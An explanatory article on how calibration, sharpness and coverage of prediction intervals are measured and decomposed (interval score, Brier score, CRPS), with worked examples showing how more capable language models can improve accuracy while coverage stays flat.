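# Whether more capable language models are better calibrated or only sharper in their predictions

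## What do calibration, sharpness and coverage mean?

A forecast of a quantity consists of an estimate and a statement of how far off that estimate may be. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can supply both, and a more capable model may improve at one without improving at the other. Most of the vocabulary for distinguishing these two kinds of improvement comes from weather forecasters and statisticians, who faced the same problem long before language models existed.

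Suppose someone asks a model to predict a country's inflation rate next year and to give a range that should contain the true figure with 90% probability. The model answers 3%, with a range from 2% to 4%. This range is called a prediction interval, and the 90% is its nominal level. Its width is 2 percentage points. If inflation turns out to be 3.4%, the interval contains the true value, and the point error (the distance between the central estimate and the true value) is 0.4 percentage points.

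We can tell almost nothing from one such answer about whether "90%" was the right confidence level, because a 90% interval should miss one time in ten, so the check needs many questions. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. A model that answers 100 questions of this kind should have about 90 hits. If the questions are independent, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so 87 or 93 hits would be unremarkable. But inflation rates are not independent, since one oil shock raises prices in many countries at once, so the real margin is wider.

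Calibration is the more general idea behind coverage: agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster with calibrated intervals has coverage of about 90% at the 90% level, 50% at the 50% level, and so on. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, the paper that fixed much of the current terminology, describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes. Nobody can judge it from the forecasts alone. Sharpness, by contrast, is how concentrated the forecasts are, whatever the outcomes turn out to be, and anyone can measure it before a single outcome is known. For intervals the usual measure is width: narrower means sharper. (Width works well for one quantity at a time. As Syrjänen (2025), in *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models*, points out, it does not extend naturally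 to forecasts of several quantities together.)

### Why one property without the other is not enough

If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, because rain follows 30% of those forecasts. But the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella on a particular day. Meteorologists call a forecast based only on the long-run record "climatology", and *Forecast verification*, a reference guide for the field, gives it as the standard example of a forecast with no sharpness.

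A second forecaster in the same town gives only 0% or 100% chances of rain, which makes the forecasts as sharp as possible. If it rains after only seven in ten of the 100% forecasts, they are also badly calibrated. Weather services usually call calibration "reliability". *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, a guide from Britain's weather service, the Met Office, describes it as how closely the forecast probabilities of an event match the actual chance of observing it.

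A language model asked about inflation can fail in the same two ways. It could answer every question with the range that has historically held 90% of all countries' inflation rates, and its coverage would stay close to 90% as long as inflation followed the historical pattern. Or it could always give a range a tenth of a percentage point wide.

Calibrated forecasters differ in sharpness because they use different information. Graziani, Rosner and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts*, compare climatology with an imaginary perfect weather model that makes full use of today's observations. Both are equally well calibrated and differ only in the information they take into account. Adding weather stations would make the perfect model's forecasts even sharper without changing their calibration.

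### Four forecasters with the same coverage

Gneiting and colleagues turned this into a simulation. In each round, the computer draws a number μ, which represents the current state of the atmosphere, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, so even someone who knows μ exactly can't predict the outcome with certainty. Four invented forecasters predict the outcome in each of 10,000 rounds.

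The ideal forecaster knows μ and states the true distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always states the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2. The unfocused forecaster knows μ but blends the true distribution with a copy of it shifted one unit up or down at random. The fourth forecaster, named after an example by Thomas Hamill, assigns each task at random to one of three students. One student always centers the forecast half a unit too high, another centers it half a unit too low, and the third centers it correctly but overstates the uncertainty, with a variance of 1.69 instead of 1.

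| Forecaster | Coverage at 50% level | Coverage at 90% level | Average width of 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 |

Coverage does not distinguish the ideal forecaster from the climatological one, who ignores current conditions, but interval width does, because the climatological intervals are 41% wider. "Probabilistic Forecasts, Calibration and Sharpness" called this result disconcerting because checks of this type had become a cornerstone of forecast evaluation. It proposed maximising sharpness subject to calibration, an aim the field has since largely adopted. Under this approach, the best forecaster is the one with the narrowest ranges among those whose probabilities match the observed frequencies.

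Results were similar with real data. In the same paper, three statistical methods predicted wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington, with 5,136 forecasts from each. Coverage at the 90% level ranged from 88.4% to 90.4%, too small a difference to choose between them, but the paper's fuller set of checks produced a clear ranking.

Strähl and Ziegel (2015) note in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that nearly everyone agrees forecasts should be calibrated, but some statisticians dispute the need for sharpness as a further criterion. The 2007 paper only conjectured that a calibrated forecaster cannot be sharper than the ideal one. Pal (2009) later proved a weak version of this conjecture in *On a Conjectured Sharpness Principle for Probabilistic Forecasting with Calibration*.

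### Checking a whole distribution

Coverage at 90% tests a forecast at a single level. When the forecast is a full probability distribution, the probability integral transform, or PIT, tests all levels at once. The PIT value is the probability that the forecast assigned to values at or below the one that occurred, written F(y), where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and y is the outcome. Say the inflation forecast was a bell curve centred on 3%, with its middle 90% between 2% and 4%. An outcome of 3.4% then has a PIT value of 0.74, which puts it at the 74th percentile of the forecast. An outcome of 4.5% has a PIT value of 0.99.

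If the probabilities are right, a tenth of outcomes should land below the forecasts' 10th percentiles, another tenth between the 10th and the 20th, and so on. A histogram of many PIT values should therefore be flat. A U shape, with outcomes piled up at both ends, usually means that the forecast distributions are too narrow. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope points to bias. The histogram also shows coverage. With 20 bars, the middle 18 hold the outcomes that fell inside the 90% intervals. A flat histogram implies that every interval between two forecast percentiles has its nominal coverage, which is why Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) treat the condition as fundamental in *Hierarchies of Calibration*. If a language model supplies only one 90% interval per question, the histogram has just three bars, for outcomes below, inside and above the interval, which should hold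 5%, 90% and 5% of the outcomes.

All four forecasters in the simulation have essentially flat PIT histograms. Hamill's forecaster is slightly off, but the cumulative share of its PIT values is always within 0.32 percentage points of the correct figure. A flat histogram is necessary for an ideal forecast but far from sufficient.

### Average calibration and calibration within groups

Hamill's forecaster passes because errors cancel. The set-up implies that the two students who aim too high or too low give intervals 3.29 wide, which contain the outcome about 86% of the time. The cautious student gives intervals 4.28 wide, with coverage of about 97%. Average coverage across the three is 89.5%, the figure in the table. Sorting the forecasts by width would show that the narrow intervals are overconfident and the wide ones too cautious.

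Conditional calibration is calibration that holds within groups of cases, not only over all cases together. Its strictest form that depends only on forecasts and outcomes is auto-calibration, which requires that among all cases given a particular forecast, the outcomes follow exactly the forecast distribution. Resin and colleagues arrange the notions of calibration in a hierarchy, with auto-calibration at the top and average notions, such as the flat PIT histogram, lower down. Stronger notions are harder to check. Resin and colleagues consider auto-calibration very difficult, if not impossible, to verify for real-valued quantities. The problem is milder for yes-or-no outcomes, because a flat PIT histogram is then equivalent to auto-calibration.

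The climatological forecaster passes even a test of auto-calibration, because it gives the same forecast every day and that forecast matches the distribution of outcomes over all days. Its fault appears only when we group the days by something outside the forecast, in this case the weather. Its 90% interval covers 98% of outcomes on an ordinary day, when μ is 0, but only 63% when μ is 2. So the intervals fail most often on unusual days, when a forecast is most useful. A model that gave every country the same inflation range would likewise fail most often for countries with a currency crisis.

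Simulations in *pintervals* (2026), which presents a software package for prediction intervals, showed this pattern across regions of the United States. Every method tested came close to the nominal level in aggregate, but within individual regions the standard methods missed it by much more than methods designed for groups did. Checking coverage group by group is difficult because it takes many cases. According to *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025), the usual summary, the average gap between each group's coverage and the target, needs a large sample in every group. With 20 questions in a group, the standard error of coverage at the 90% level is nearly 7 percentage points, so an evaluator who divides the data into many small groups will find many apparent failures by chance.

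### Scoring an interval

Coverage and average width can together favour the worse of two forecasts. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which historical data show that 60% of patients recover from a treatment within four years and 80% within five. Two doctors are asked for a 60% interval. Alice tells every patient "zero to four years". Bob tells a random three-quarters of the patients "zero to five years" and tells the rest that they will recover immediately, which is an interval of zero width. His intervals are right for 80% of three-quarters of the patients, which is 60%, the same coverage as Alice's. Their average width is 3.75 years, against 4 for Alice's. Bob therefore matches Alice on coverage and does better on width, even though no patient should want his forecast.

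The standard defence is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns a number to each forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports their true beliefs, so that shading the answer can never improve the expected score. Written out, with s(F, y) as the penalty for forecast F when y occurs, the rule is proper if the average penalty over outcomes drawn from a distribution G is lowest when F equals G. (Older papers often let higher scores be better. Most recent ones, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), let lower be better, the convention followed here.)

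Many reasonable-looking scores are improper. One is the count of how often a forecaster's interval contains the true value, since a forecaster can get a perfect score by always answering "between minus infinity and infinity". A subtler example is the score used until the 2018/2019 edition of FluSight, the influenza forecasting contest of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also gave credit for probability placed near the true value. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that this score was easy for public health officials to interpret but improper.

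For a single interval the usual proper choice is the interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace back to work by Dunsmore and Winkler around 1970. For an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, and a true value y, it is

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y) if y is below l, or + (2/α) × (y − u) if y is above u.

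Inside the interval only the width counts. For a 90% interval α is 0.1, so 2/α is 20, and each point by which the outcome lies outside adds 20 to the score. Take the inflation interval from 2% to 4%:

- If inflation is 3.4%, the interval is a hit and the score is its width, 2.
- If inflation is 4.5%, the interval misses by 0.5 and the score is 2 + 20 × 0.5 = 12.

A narrower interval, from 2.5% to 3.5%, would have scored 1 in the first case and 21 in the second, while a wider one, from 0% to 6%, would have scored 6 in both.

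The factor of 20 makes the score proper. Raising the upper bound by a small amount always adds that amount to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 20 times that amount whenever the outcome lies above the bound. These effects balance on average when the chance of an outcome above the bound is one in twenty. The same holds at the lower end, so forecasters get the best expected score by setting their bounds at the 5th and 95th percentiles of what they actually believe. Bob's trick also fails under this score, because at the 60% level, where the factor is 5, Alice scores 4 for a patient who recovers after three years, while Bob averages 7.5.

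Gneiting and Raftery tested the score on a simulated series whose volatility changes from step to step, using 100,000 forecasts at the 95% level. Intervals built from the true distribution at each step had coverage of 95.01%, an average width of 4.00 and an average score of 9.55. A second method, designed to minimise average width at the same nominal coverage, had coverage of 94.98% and an average width of 3.79, but scored worse, at 10.64. It reduced the average width by shrinking the interval to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest.

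Scores like these are directly comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions. Inflation is easier to predict in a country with steady prices than in one with a collapsing currency, so a model asked mostly about countries with steady prices would have a lower interval score without being any better at forecasting.

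## How can predictions improve while coverage stays flat?

A prediction interval contains the true value when the error in the central estimate is no larger than the distance from that estimate to the edge of the interval. In the inflation forecast of 3%, with a range from 2% to 4%, that distance is 1 percentage point. Suppose a better model halves every error and every range, so the distance becomes 0.5 points. An error of 0.4 points, which was a hit, becomes 0.2 and is still a hit, while an error of 1.5 points, which was a miss, becomes 0.75 and is still a miss. Coverage stays the same even though the estimates are more accurate and the ranges are narrower.

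### The coverage formula

To calculate what happens when errors and ranges shrink by different amounts, the simplest assumption is that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Its standard deviation, s, is the actual spread of the errors, which an evaluator can estimate only after learning the true values. The model builds its intervals as if the standard deviation were σ, the spread it states. Its 90% interval runs from zσ below its central estimate to zσ above it, where z is 1.645 because 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre.

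The interval contains the true value if the error, in either direction, is at most zσ. Dividing both sides by s expresses the error in units of its own standard deviation, which makes it a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This variable has to lie between −zσ/s and zσ/s. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x, the chance of a hit is Φ(zσ/s) − Φ(−zσ/s). The bell curve is symmetric, so this simplifies to

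coverage = 2Φ(zσ/s) − 1.

The nominal level fixes z, so coverage depends only on σ/s, the width-to-error ratio. At the 90% level, a ratio of 1.25 gives coverage of 96%, 1 gives 90%, 0.75 gives 78%, 0.5 gives 59% and 0.25 gives 32%. The formula also fits psychologists' findings about people. Soll and Klayman (2004) report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's ranges are sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be. For 90% intervals, a ratio of 0.4 implies coverage of 49%, which is within the 30% to 60% that people typically achieve.

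Weather forecasters use nearly the same ratio. They run many slightly different simulations and compare the spread among them with the typical error of their average. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, defines this "spread/skill ratio" with a small correction for the number of simulations. Values below 1 usually mean too little spread. The ratio can stay constant while both of its parts change. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) describes a model that forecasts storms with 16 simulations. Their spread grows as the forecast reaches further ahead, but the error grows in proportion, so the ratio stays near 0.43. If the errors were normally distributed, 90% intervals built from that spread would have coverage of about 52% however far ahead the forecast reached.

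### Four cases

The interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width, does depend on the size of the errors as well as on the ratio. For normal errors centred on zero, its expected value is

2zσ + (4/α) × [s φ(zσ/s) − zσ (1 − Φ(zσ/s))],

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and α is 0.1 for a 90% interval. The first term is the width and the second is the average penalty. Halving both s and σ halves the whole score.

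The first row of the table shows a model whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 but whose ranges imply a standard deviation of only 5. The other rows show three ways a successor could halve the errors.

| Case | Actual spread, s | Stated spread, σ | Ratio, σ/s | Interval width | Coverage | Expected interval score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 16.45 | 59% | 63 |
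| Errors and ranges both halve | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 8.22 | 59% | 31 |
| Only the errors halve | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 16.45 | 90% | 21 |
| Errors halve, ranges shrink by 70% | 5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 4.93 | 38% | 45 |

All three successors have a better interval score than the original model, including the one whose coverage falls from 59% to 38%. That model is more overconfident than the original, but its misses are smaller and its ranges much narrower. Its score would be as bad as the original model's only if its stated spread fell to about 0.64, where coverage would be 17%. So a better interval score is not evidence of better calibration. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) shows that accuracy and coverage can diverge in practice. Larger models estimated population statistics more accurately, but none of the eleven models tested had coverage above 44% for its 95% intervals.

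Coverage can also improve without the model getting any better at judging its own uncertainty. If its errors halve while its ranges stay the same width, coverage rises from 59% to the correct 90%, because the errors have shrunk to the size the ranges always implied. If the errors halved again and the ranges still did not change, coverage would rise to 99.9% and the model would be badly underconfident. The model with flat coverage has arguably done more to adjust its ranges, since it narrowed them in proportion to its errors, but it remained as overconfident as before.

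Coverage alone therefore cannot show which of these changes took place, so an evaluator also needs the interval width and the point error. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked eleven language models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions about future events. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same coverage, 74.6% and 75.3%, but the older GPT-5.1 had a clearly better interval score.

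### The same pattern in human experts

In *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) measured coverage, width and point error together. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 IT professionals for 90% intervals on 40 questions, half about the university and half about the IT industry. Each group was expert on one half and novice on the other, which separates the effect of knowledge from other differences between the groups.

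On questions with percentages as answers, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth and their ranges were narrower. The two effects nearly cancelled, leaving coverage at 44% for experts and 41% for novices, which was not a statistically reliable difference. On questions about quantities, such as the number of students enrolled, the experts again had smaller errors, but their ranges were no narrower, and their coverage was higher, at 43% against 36% for novices. The first result resembles the case in which errors and ranges both halve, and the second the case in which only errors halve. McKenzie and colleagues suspected that the second result was an exception caused by the huge numbers in the IT questions, whose answers averaged more than 27 billion.

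Most people do not expect coverage to stay flat while predictions improve. In a second experiment, 136 students predicted that experts would have coverage of about 75% on the percentage questions. They also predicted, correctly, that experts would give narrower ranges and have smaller errors.

### Errors that lean in one direction

The formula so far assumes that errors average zero. A model that tends to guess too high or too low has a bias, b, which is its average error. If the errors have mean b and standard deviation s around that mean, the chance of a hit becomes

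coverage = Φ((zσ − b)/s) − Φ((−zσ − b)/s).

When b = 0, this reduces to the earlier formula. If s and σ are both 5, the width is 16.45 and the ratio is 1. With a bias of 10, coverage is 36%. Moving the centre of the intervals toward the truth, so that the bias falls to 5, raises coverage to 74%, and removing the bias raises it to 90%, all without changing the width. The coverage of 36% is low because the ranges are in the wrong place, but an evaluator who saw only that figure might conclude that the model should state wider ranges.

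Coverage now depends on b/s as well as σ/s, so greater precision can lower it. Suppose a model has a constant bias of 5 and a stated spread that always equals the actual spread. As both spreads fall from 10 to 5 to 2.5, coverage falls from 86% to 74% to 36%. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2019) describes such intervals as narrowing around the wrong value. It proposes a check called bias-eliminated coverage, which counts how often the intervals contain the average estimate instead of the true value. In this example it would be 90% at all three spreads, which would show that bias is the only problem.

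Bias also affects the ratio when s is computed as the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error), as many evaluators do, because that error includes the bias. In the example with a bias of 10, the error is 11.2, so the ratio appears to be 0.45, as if the ranges were too narrow. The simpler formula would then predict coverage of 54%, but the true coverage is 36%. A biased forecast may still be useful. Graziani and colleagues note that a sharp but biased weather forecast can have a smaller squared error than one based on long-run averages.

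### Correct on average but wrong for each group

Errors also differ in size from question to question. Suppose half the questions are easy for a model, with an error standard deviation of 4, and half are hard, with a standard deviation of 8. The model can't distinguish them, so its 90% range always extends 10.5 on either side of its estimate. Its coverage is 99% on the easy questions and 81% on the hard ones, which averages to 90%. The model is perfectly calibrated by the usual test, but it is underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident on the hard ones.

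A model that could tell easy questions from hard ones would give ranges of 6.6 on either side for the easy ones and 13.2 for the hard ones. Coverage would be 90% in both groups, leaving the average unchanged, but the expected interval score would improve from 28.2 to 24.8. Average coverage also depends on the mix of questions. If three-quarters of them were hard, the first model's coverage would drop to 86%, so a difference in coverage between two benchmarks may reflect only how hard their questions are.

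Language models have uneven coverage of this kind. In one test, Qin and Andriushchenko let models search a news archive as often as they liked before answering. Across all the models, coverage was about 86% when a model searched once and 65% when it searched five times. The researchers attribute the drop to models searching more on harder questions, not to any harm from searching.

Coverage within a group can be misleading when the group is selected by outcome. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) examined three leading weather models that rely wholly or partly on AI, and found lower coverage on days when the actual temperature or rainfall was extreme for the place and date. Some of this drop would appear even in a perfect forecast, because selecting the highest outcomes also selects the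 occasions when the forecast was too low. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals would contain only about 60% of the outcomes in the top 5%. Groups based on something known in advance, such as the region or the topic, avoid this problem.

Variation in width can also lower coverage. If the actual spread is always 5 but the model states 2.5 on a random half of the questions and 7.5 on the rest, its average width is right. But its coverage falls to 79%, because the wide ranges gain fewer hits than the narrow ones lose. So a ratio of 1 between average stated spread and actual spread does not prove calibration. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, prove that spread and error can match in a weather ensemble even when its forecasts consistently exaggerate departures from normal conditions. They warn that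 adjusting the spread until the two match can make such forecasts worse.

### Limits of the normal model

Coverage stays flat when errors and ranges shrink in proportion, whether or not the errors are normal, as long as their distribution keeps its shape. The specific numbers, such as 59% for a ratio of 0.5, depend on the normal assumption and can be far off if the errors are not normal.

A single s makes little sense for questions whose answers range from fractions to billions. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms before computing the interval score, so that an error of a factor of two counts the same for small and large numbers. The coverage formula also works on logarithms, with s as the spread of proportional errors.

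Heavy tails are a more serious problem. A heavy-tailed distribution produces very large errors more often than a bell curve does. Hjort (2026), in *Estimation in moderately misspecified models*, notes that the normal distribution is often too light-tailed for real data and suggests the t-distribution, which has a similar shape but more extreme values. If errors follow a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has markedly heavy tails, and the model bases its ranges on a normal distribution with exactly the right standard deviation, coverage is 67% at the 50% level, 93% at the 90% level and 98% at the 99% level. The model therefore appears underconfident at the lower levels and overconfident at the highest, where it misses twice as often as it should.

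A few blunders can make the ratio almost useless for predicting coverage. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 on 19 questions out of 20, but 40 on the twentieth, perhaps because it misreads the units. The standard deviation of all its errors is about 9.2. If it states a spread of 5, the ratio is 0.55 and the formula predicts coverage of 63%. Actual coverage is 96%, because the model's ranges are far too wide for most questions and far too narrow for the rest. A successor that fixed only the blunders would have a much smaller root-mean-square error, but its coverage would hardly rise.

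Models' stated ranges may not follow a bell curve either. For a normal distribution, a 99% interval is 1.57 times as wide as a 90% interval. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found that 99% intervals from several language models contained the true value only 65% of the time on average. They attribute this to the models behaving as if they were sampling from their own beliefs with the tails cut off. Such a model would widen its ranges too little when asked for more confidence, and Qin and Andriushchenko observed this in three models at the 80%, 90% and 95% levels. A width-to-error ratio calculated at one level may therefore be wrong at another.

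## How do scoring rules separate calibration from sharpness?

A better interval score can mean that a model's estimates are closer to the truth, that its ranges fit its errors better, or both, and the total does not show which. Meteorologists worked out how to split a score into separate components, starting with forecasts of yes-or-no events such as rain. They had plenty of forecasts to check, since the US National Weather Service began giving the public rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984).

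### The Brier score and its three parts

The standard score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and evaluators report the average over many forecasts. Like the interval score, the Brier score is proper.

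The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) that the average splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate them, we group the questions by stated probability. Suppose group k contains n_k of the N questions, all with the stated probability P_k, and the event happens in a share f_k of them. If f is the share of events over all N questions, then

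- reliability = Σ (n_k/N) × (P_k − f_k)²
- resolution = Σ (n_k/N) × (f_k − f)²
- uncertainty = f × (1 − f).

Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name a high value is bad. It is zero if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other stated probability. Resolution measures how much the frequency of events differs between forecasts with different stated probabilities. It is zero if events happen equally often whatever the forecaster stated. It is subtracted, so higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and equals the score of a forecaster who always states the overall frequency of events.

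The split follows from the average squared error of a single group, which is (P_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k). The first term is the error from stating the wrong probability, and the second remains even when a forecaster states f_k exactly. Averaged over all groups, the second term equals uncertainty minus resolution, so it shrinks as the groups' frequencies move away from the overall frequency.

### Two models, 200 questions

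Suppose two language models answer the same 200 yes-or-no questions, half of which come true. Each model uses only two probabilities.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher forecast | 70% on 100 questions, 60 come true | 90% on 100 questions, 80 come true |
| Lower forecast | 30% on 100 questions, 40 come true | 10% on 100 questions, 20 come true |
| Reliability | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Resolution | 0.01 | 0.09 |
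| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Both models are overconfident by 10 percentage points in both groups, so reliability is 0.1² = 0.01 for each. The frequencies in Model A's groups, 60% and 40%, are 10 points from the overall 50%, which gives a resolution of 0.01. The frequencies in Model B's groups are 30 points away, which gives a resolution of 0.09. Model B's entire gain in the Brier score therefore comes from resolution. Someone who saw only the Brier scores might think that Model B was better calibrated, even though a calibration check would show no improvement.

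Model A would also have scored 0.25 by answering 50% to every question. Its forecasts contain some information, but its overconfidence worsens its score by exactly as much as that information improves it.

In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert obtains the same three numbers by comparing the average scores of the model's original forecasts, recalibrated versions of them, and a constant reference forecast. Recalibration replaces each stated probability with the frequency in its group, so Model A's 70% becomes 60% and Model B's 90% becomes 80%. The recalibrated forecasts score 0.24 for Model A and 0.16 for Model B. Reliability is the improvement from recalibration, which is 0.01 for both models. Resolution is the reference forecast's score of 0.25 minus the recalibrated score, which gives 0.01 for Model A and 0.09 for Model B.

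This procedure also works with proper scores other than the Brier score. Bröcker had already shown in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that proper scores in general split into terms for reliability and resolution. An evaluator can therefore apply the procedure to forecasts of quantities, given a suitable score and a way to recalibrate.

### CRPS and pinball loss

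A probability distribution for a quantity contains a yes-or-no forecast for every possible threshold. The earlier inflation forecast, a bell curve with its middle 90% between 2% and 4%, implies a 5% chance that inflation will be at or below 2%, a 50% chance that it will be at or below 3%, and a 95% chance that it will be at or below 4%. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the Brier scores for all these thresholds:

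CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability of a value at or below z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y is at or below z and 0 otherwise.

CRPS has the same unit as the quantity being forecast. In the example, it is 0.24 percentage points if inflation is 3.4%, and 1.16 if inflation is 4.5%. For a forecast of exactly 3% with no stated uncertainty, CRPS equals the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is 0.4 and 1.5 in these two cases. CRPS, unlike a Brier score at a single threshold, depends on how far the forecast was from the outcome, so the two scores can rank the same language models differently.

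CRPS also distinguishes forecasters with the same coverage. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the average CRPS was 0.56 for the ideal forecaster, 0.61 for Hamill's, 0.63 for the unfocused one and 0.78 for the climatological one.

Pinball loss scores a single predicted quantile, such as the 95th percentile. If the forecaster puts the quantile at level τ at x, and the outcome is y, the loss is

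τ × (y − x) if y is above x, or (1 − τ) × (x − y) if y is below x.

In the inflation forecast, the 95th percentile is 4%. An outcome of 4.5% gives a loss of 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, and an outcome of 3.4% gives 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. The loss is lopsided because outcomes should exceed a 95th percentile only one time in twenty.

Both CRPS and the interval score are sums of pinball losses. CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1. The interval score for a 90% interval is 20 times the summed losses of its ends, the 5th and 95th percentiles. If the outcome is 4.5% and the lower end is 2%, the lower end's loss is 0.05 × 2.5 = 0.125. Adding 0.475 for the upper end and multiplying by 20 gives 12, the same result as the interval score formula.

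### Taking CRPS apart

Hans Hersbach proposed the best-known split of CRPS in 2000 for ensembles, the sets of simulations that weather services run. If an ensemble's 20 values are sorted from lowest to highest, 18 lie below the gap between the 18th and 19th, so the ensemble implies a 90% chance that the outcome will be below that gap. If outcomes are below it only 80% of the time, and the gap is half a degree wide on average, the gap adds roughly 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.005 degrees to the reliability term, which is the sum over all gaps. Uncertainty is the CRPS of a forecast that always gives the long-run distribution of outcomes, and resolution is reliability plus uncertainty minus the ensemble's CRPS.

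Siegert criticises this method on three grounds. Resolution is calculated as a remainder, so it can be negative. The reliability term checks only average calibration, as a PIT histogram does, so it can miss errors that cancel, like those of Hamill's three students. And the method doesn't show how to recalibrate the forecasts.

Comparing scores before and after recalibration measures miscalibration for the Brier score, but it usually fails for the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Every forecast distribution is usually different, so grouping identical forecasts leaves one forecast and one outcome in each group. The recalibrated forecast is then the outcome itself, which scores a perfect zero, so the method counts the entire CRPS as miscalibration.

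Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, solve this with isotonic regression, which fits data so that the fitted values never fall as the input rises. Their method finds the recalibrated distributions with the lowest average CRPS, but never turns a forecast of higher values into a forecast of lower ones, which stops it from simply copying the outcomes. Miscalibration is again the improvement from recalibration, and resolution, which they call discrimination, is the recalibrated forecasts' improvement over the long-run distribution; neither can be negative.

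Different methods of decomposing CRPS can give very different estimates of miscalibration. Arnold and colleagues applied several to the same one-day-ahead forecasts of rainfall at Frankfurt Airport, which had an average CRPS of 0.75. Their slightly modified version of Hersbach's method put miscalibration at 0.08. Splitting the Brier score at every threshold gave 0.16, splitting the pinball loss at every level gave 0.18, and their isotonic method gave 0.34. They prefer the isotonic method because it evaluates each distribution as a whole and is meant to measure a stricter form of calibration. Reported "calibration components" of CRPS are therefore comparable only between studies that used the same method.

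The isotonic method has its own problem when forecasts differ in spread. Two bell curves with different spreads always cross somewhere, so neither is a forecast of higher values throughout. If most pairs of forecasts cross, the constraint has little effect and the recalibrated forecasts again come close to copying the outcomes. Arnold and colleagues address this by cutting off the far tails, where many of the crossings occur. The problem is likely to arise with language models that give a different spread for every question.

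### Taking the interval score apart

The interval score splits most simply into the width and the penalties for misses. For a 90% interval, the average score is

average width + 20 × average distance outside the interval,

where a hit counts as a distance of zero. It is tempting to read the width as sharpness and the penalties as miscalibration. The width does measure sharpness. But even perfectly calibrated 90% intervals miss one time in ten, so some of the penalties have nothing to do with miscalibration.

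Recalibration separates calibration from sharpness by keeping a model's central estimates and adjusting the widths of its intervals to match the actual spread of its errors. The table includes the earlier model, whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 but whose ranges imply only 5, and three successors whose errors are half as large as that model's. All errors are normal and centred on zero.

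| Case | Width | Miss penalties | Interval score | Score after recalibration | Miscalibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 16.45 | 46.21 | 62.66 | 41.25 | 21.41 |
| Errors and ranges both halve | 8.22 | 23.11 | 31.33 | 20.63 | 10.70 |
| Only the errors halve | 16.45 | 4.18 | 20.63 | 20.63 | 0 |
| Errors halve, ranges shrink by 70% | 4.93 | 39.97 | 44.90 | 20.63 | 24.27 |

All three successors score 20.63 after recalibration because their estimates are equally good, so the differences between their actual scores come entirely from miscalibration. The successor with the narrowest ranges has a better total score than the original model, but it is worse calibrated.

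When a model's errors and ranges both halve, coverage stays at 59%, but the miscalibration term halves because it has the same unit as the quantity being predicted. An evaluator who reported only the raw term might conclude that calibration had improved, even though coverage had not changed. Miscalibration's share of the score stays at 34%, which makes the share a better guide than the raw term to whether the model has become less overconfident relative to its errors.

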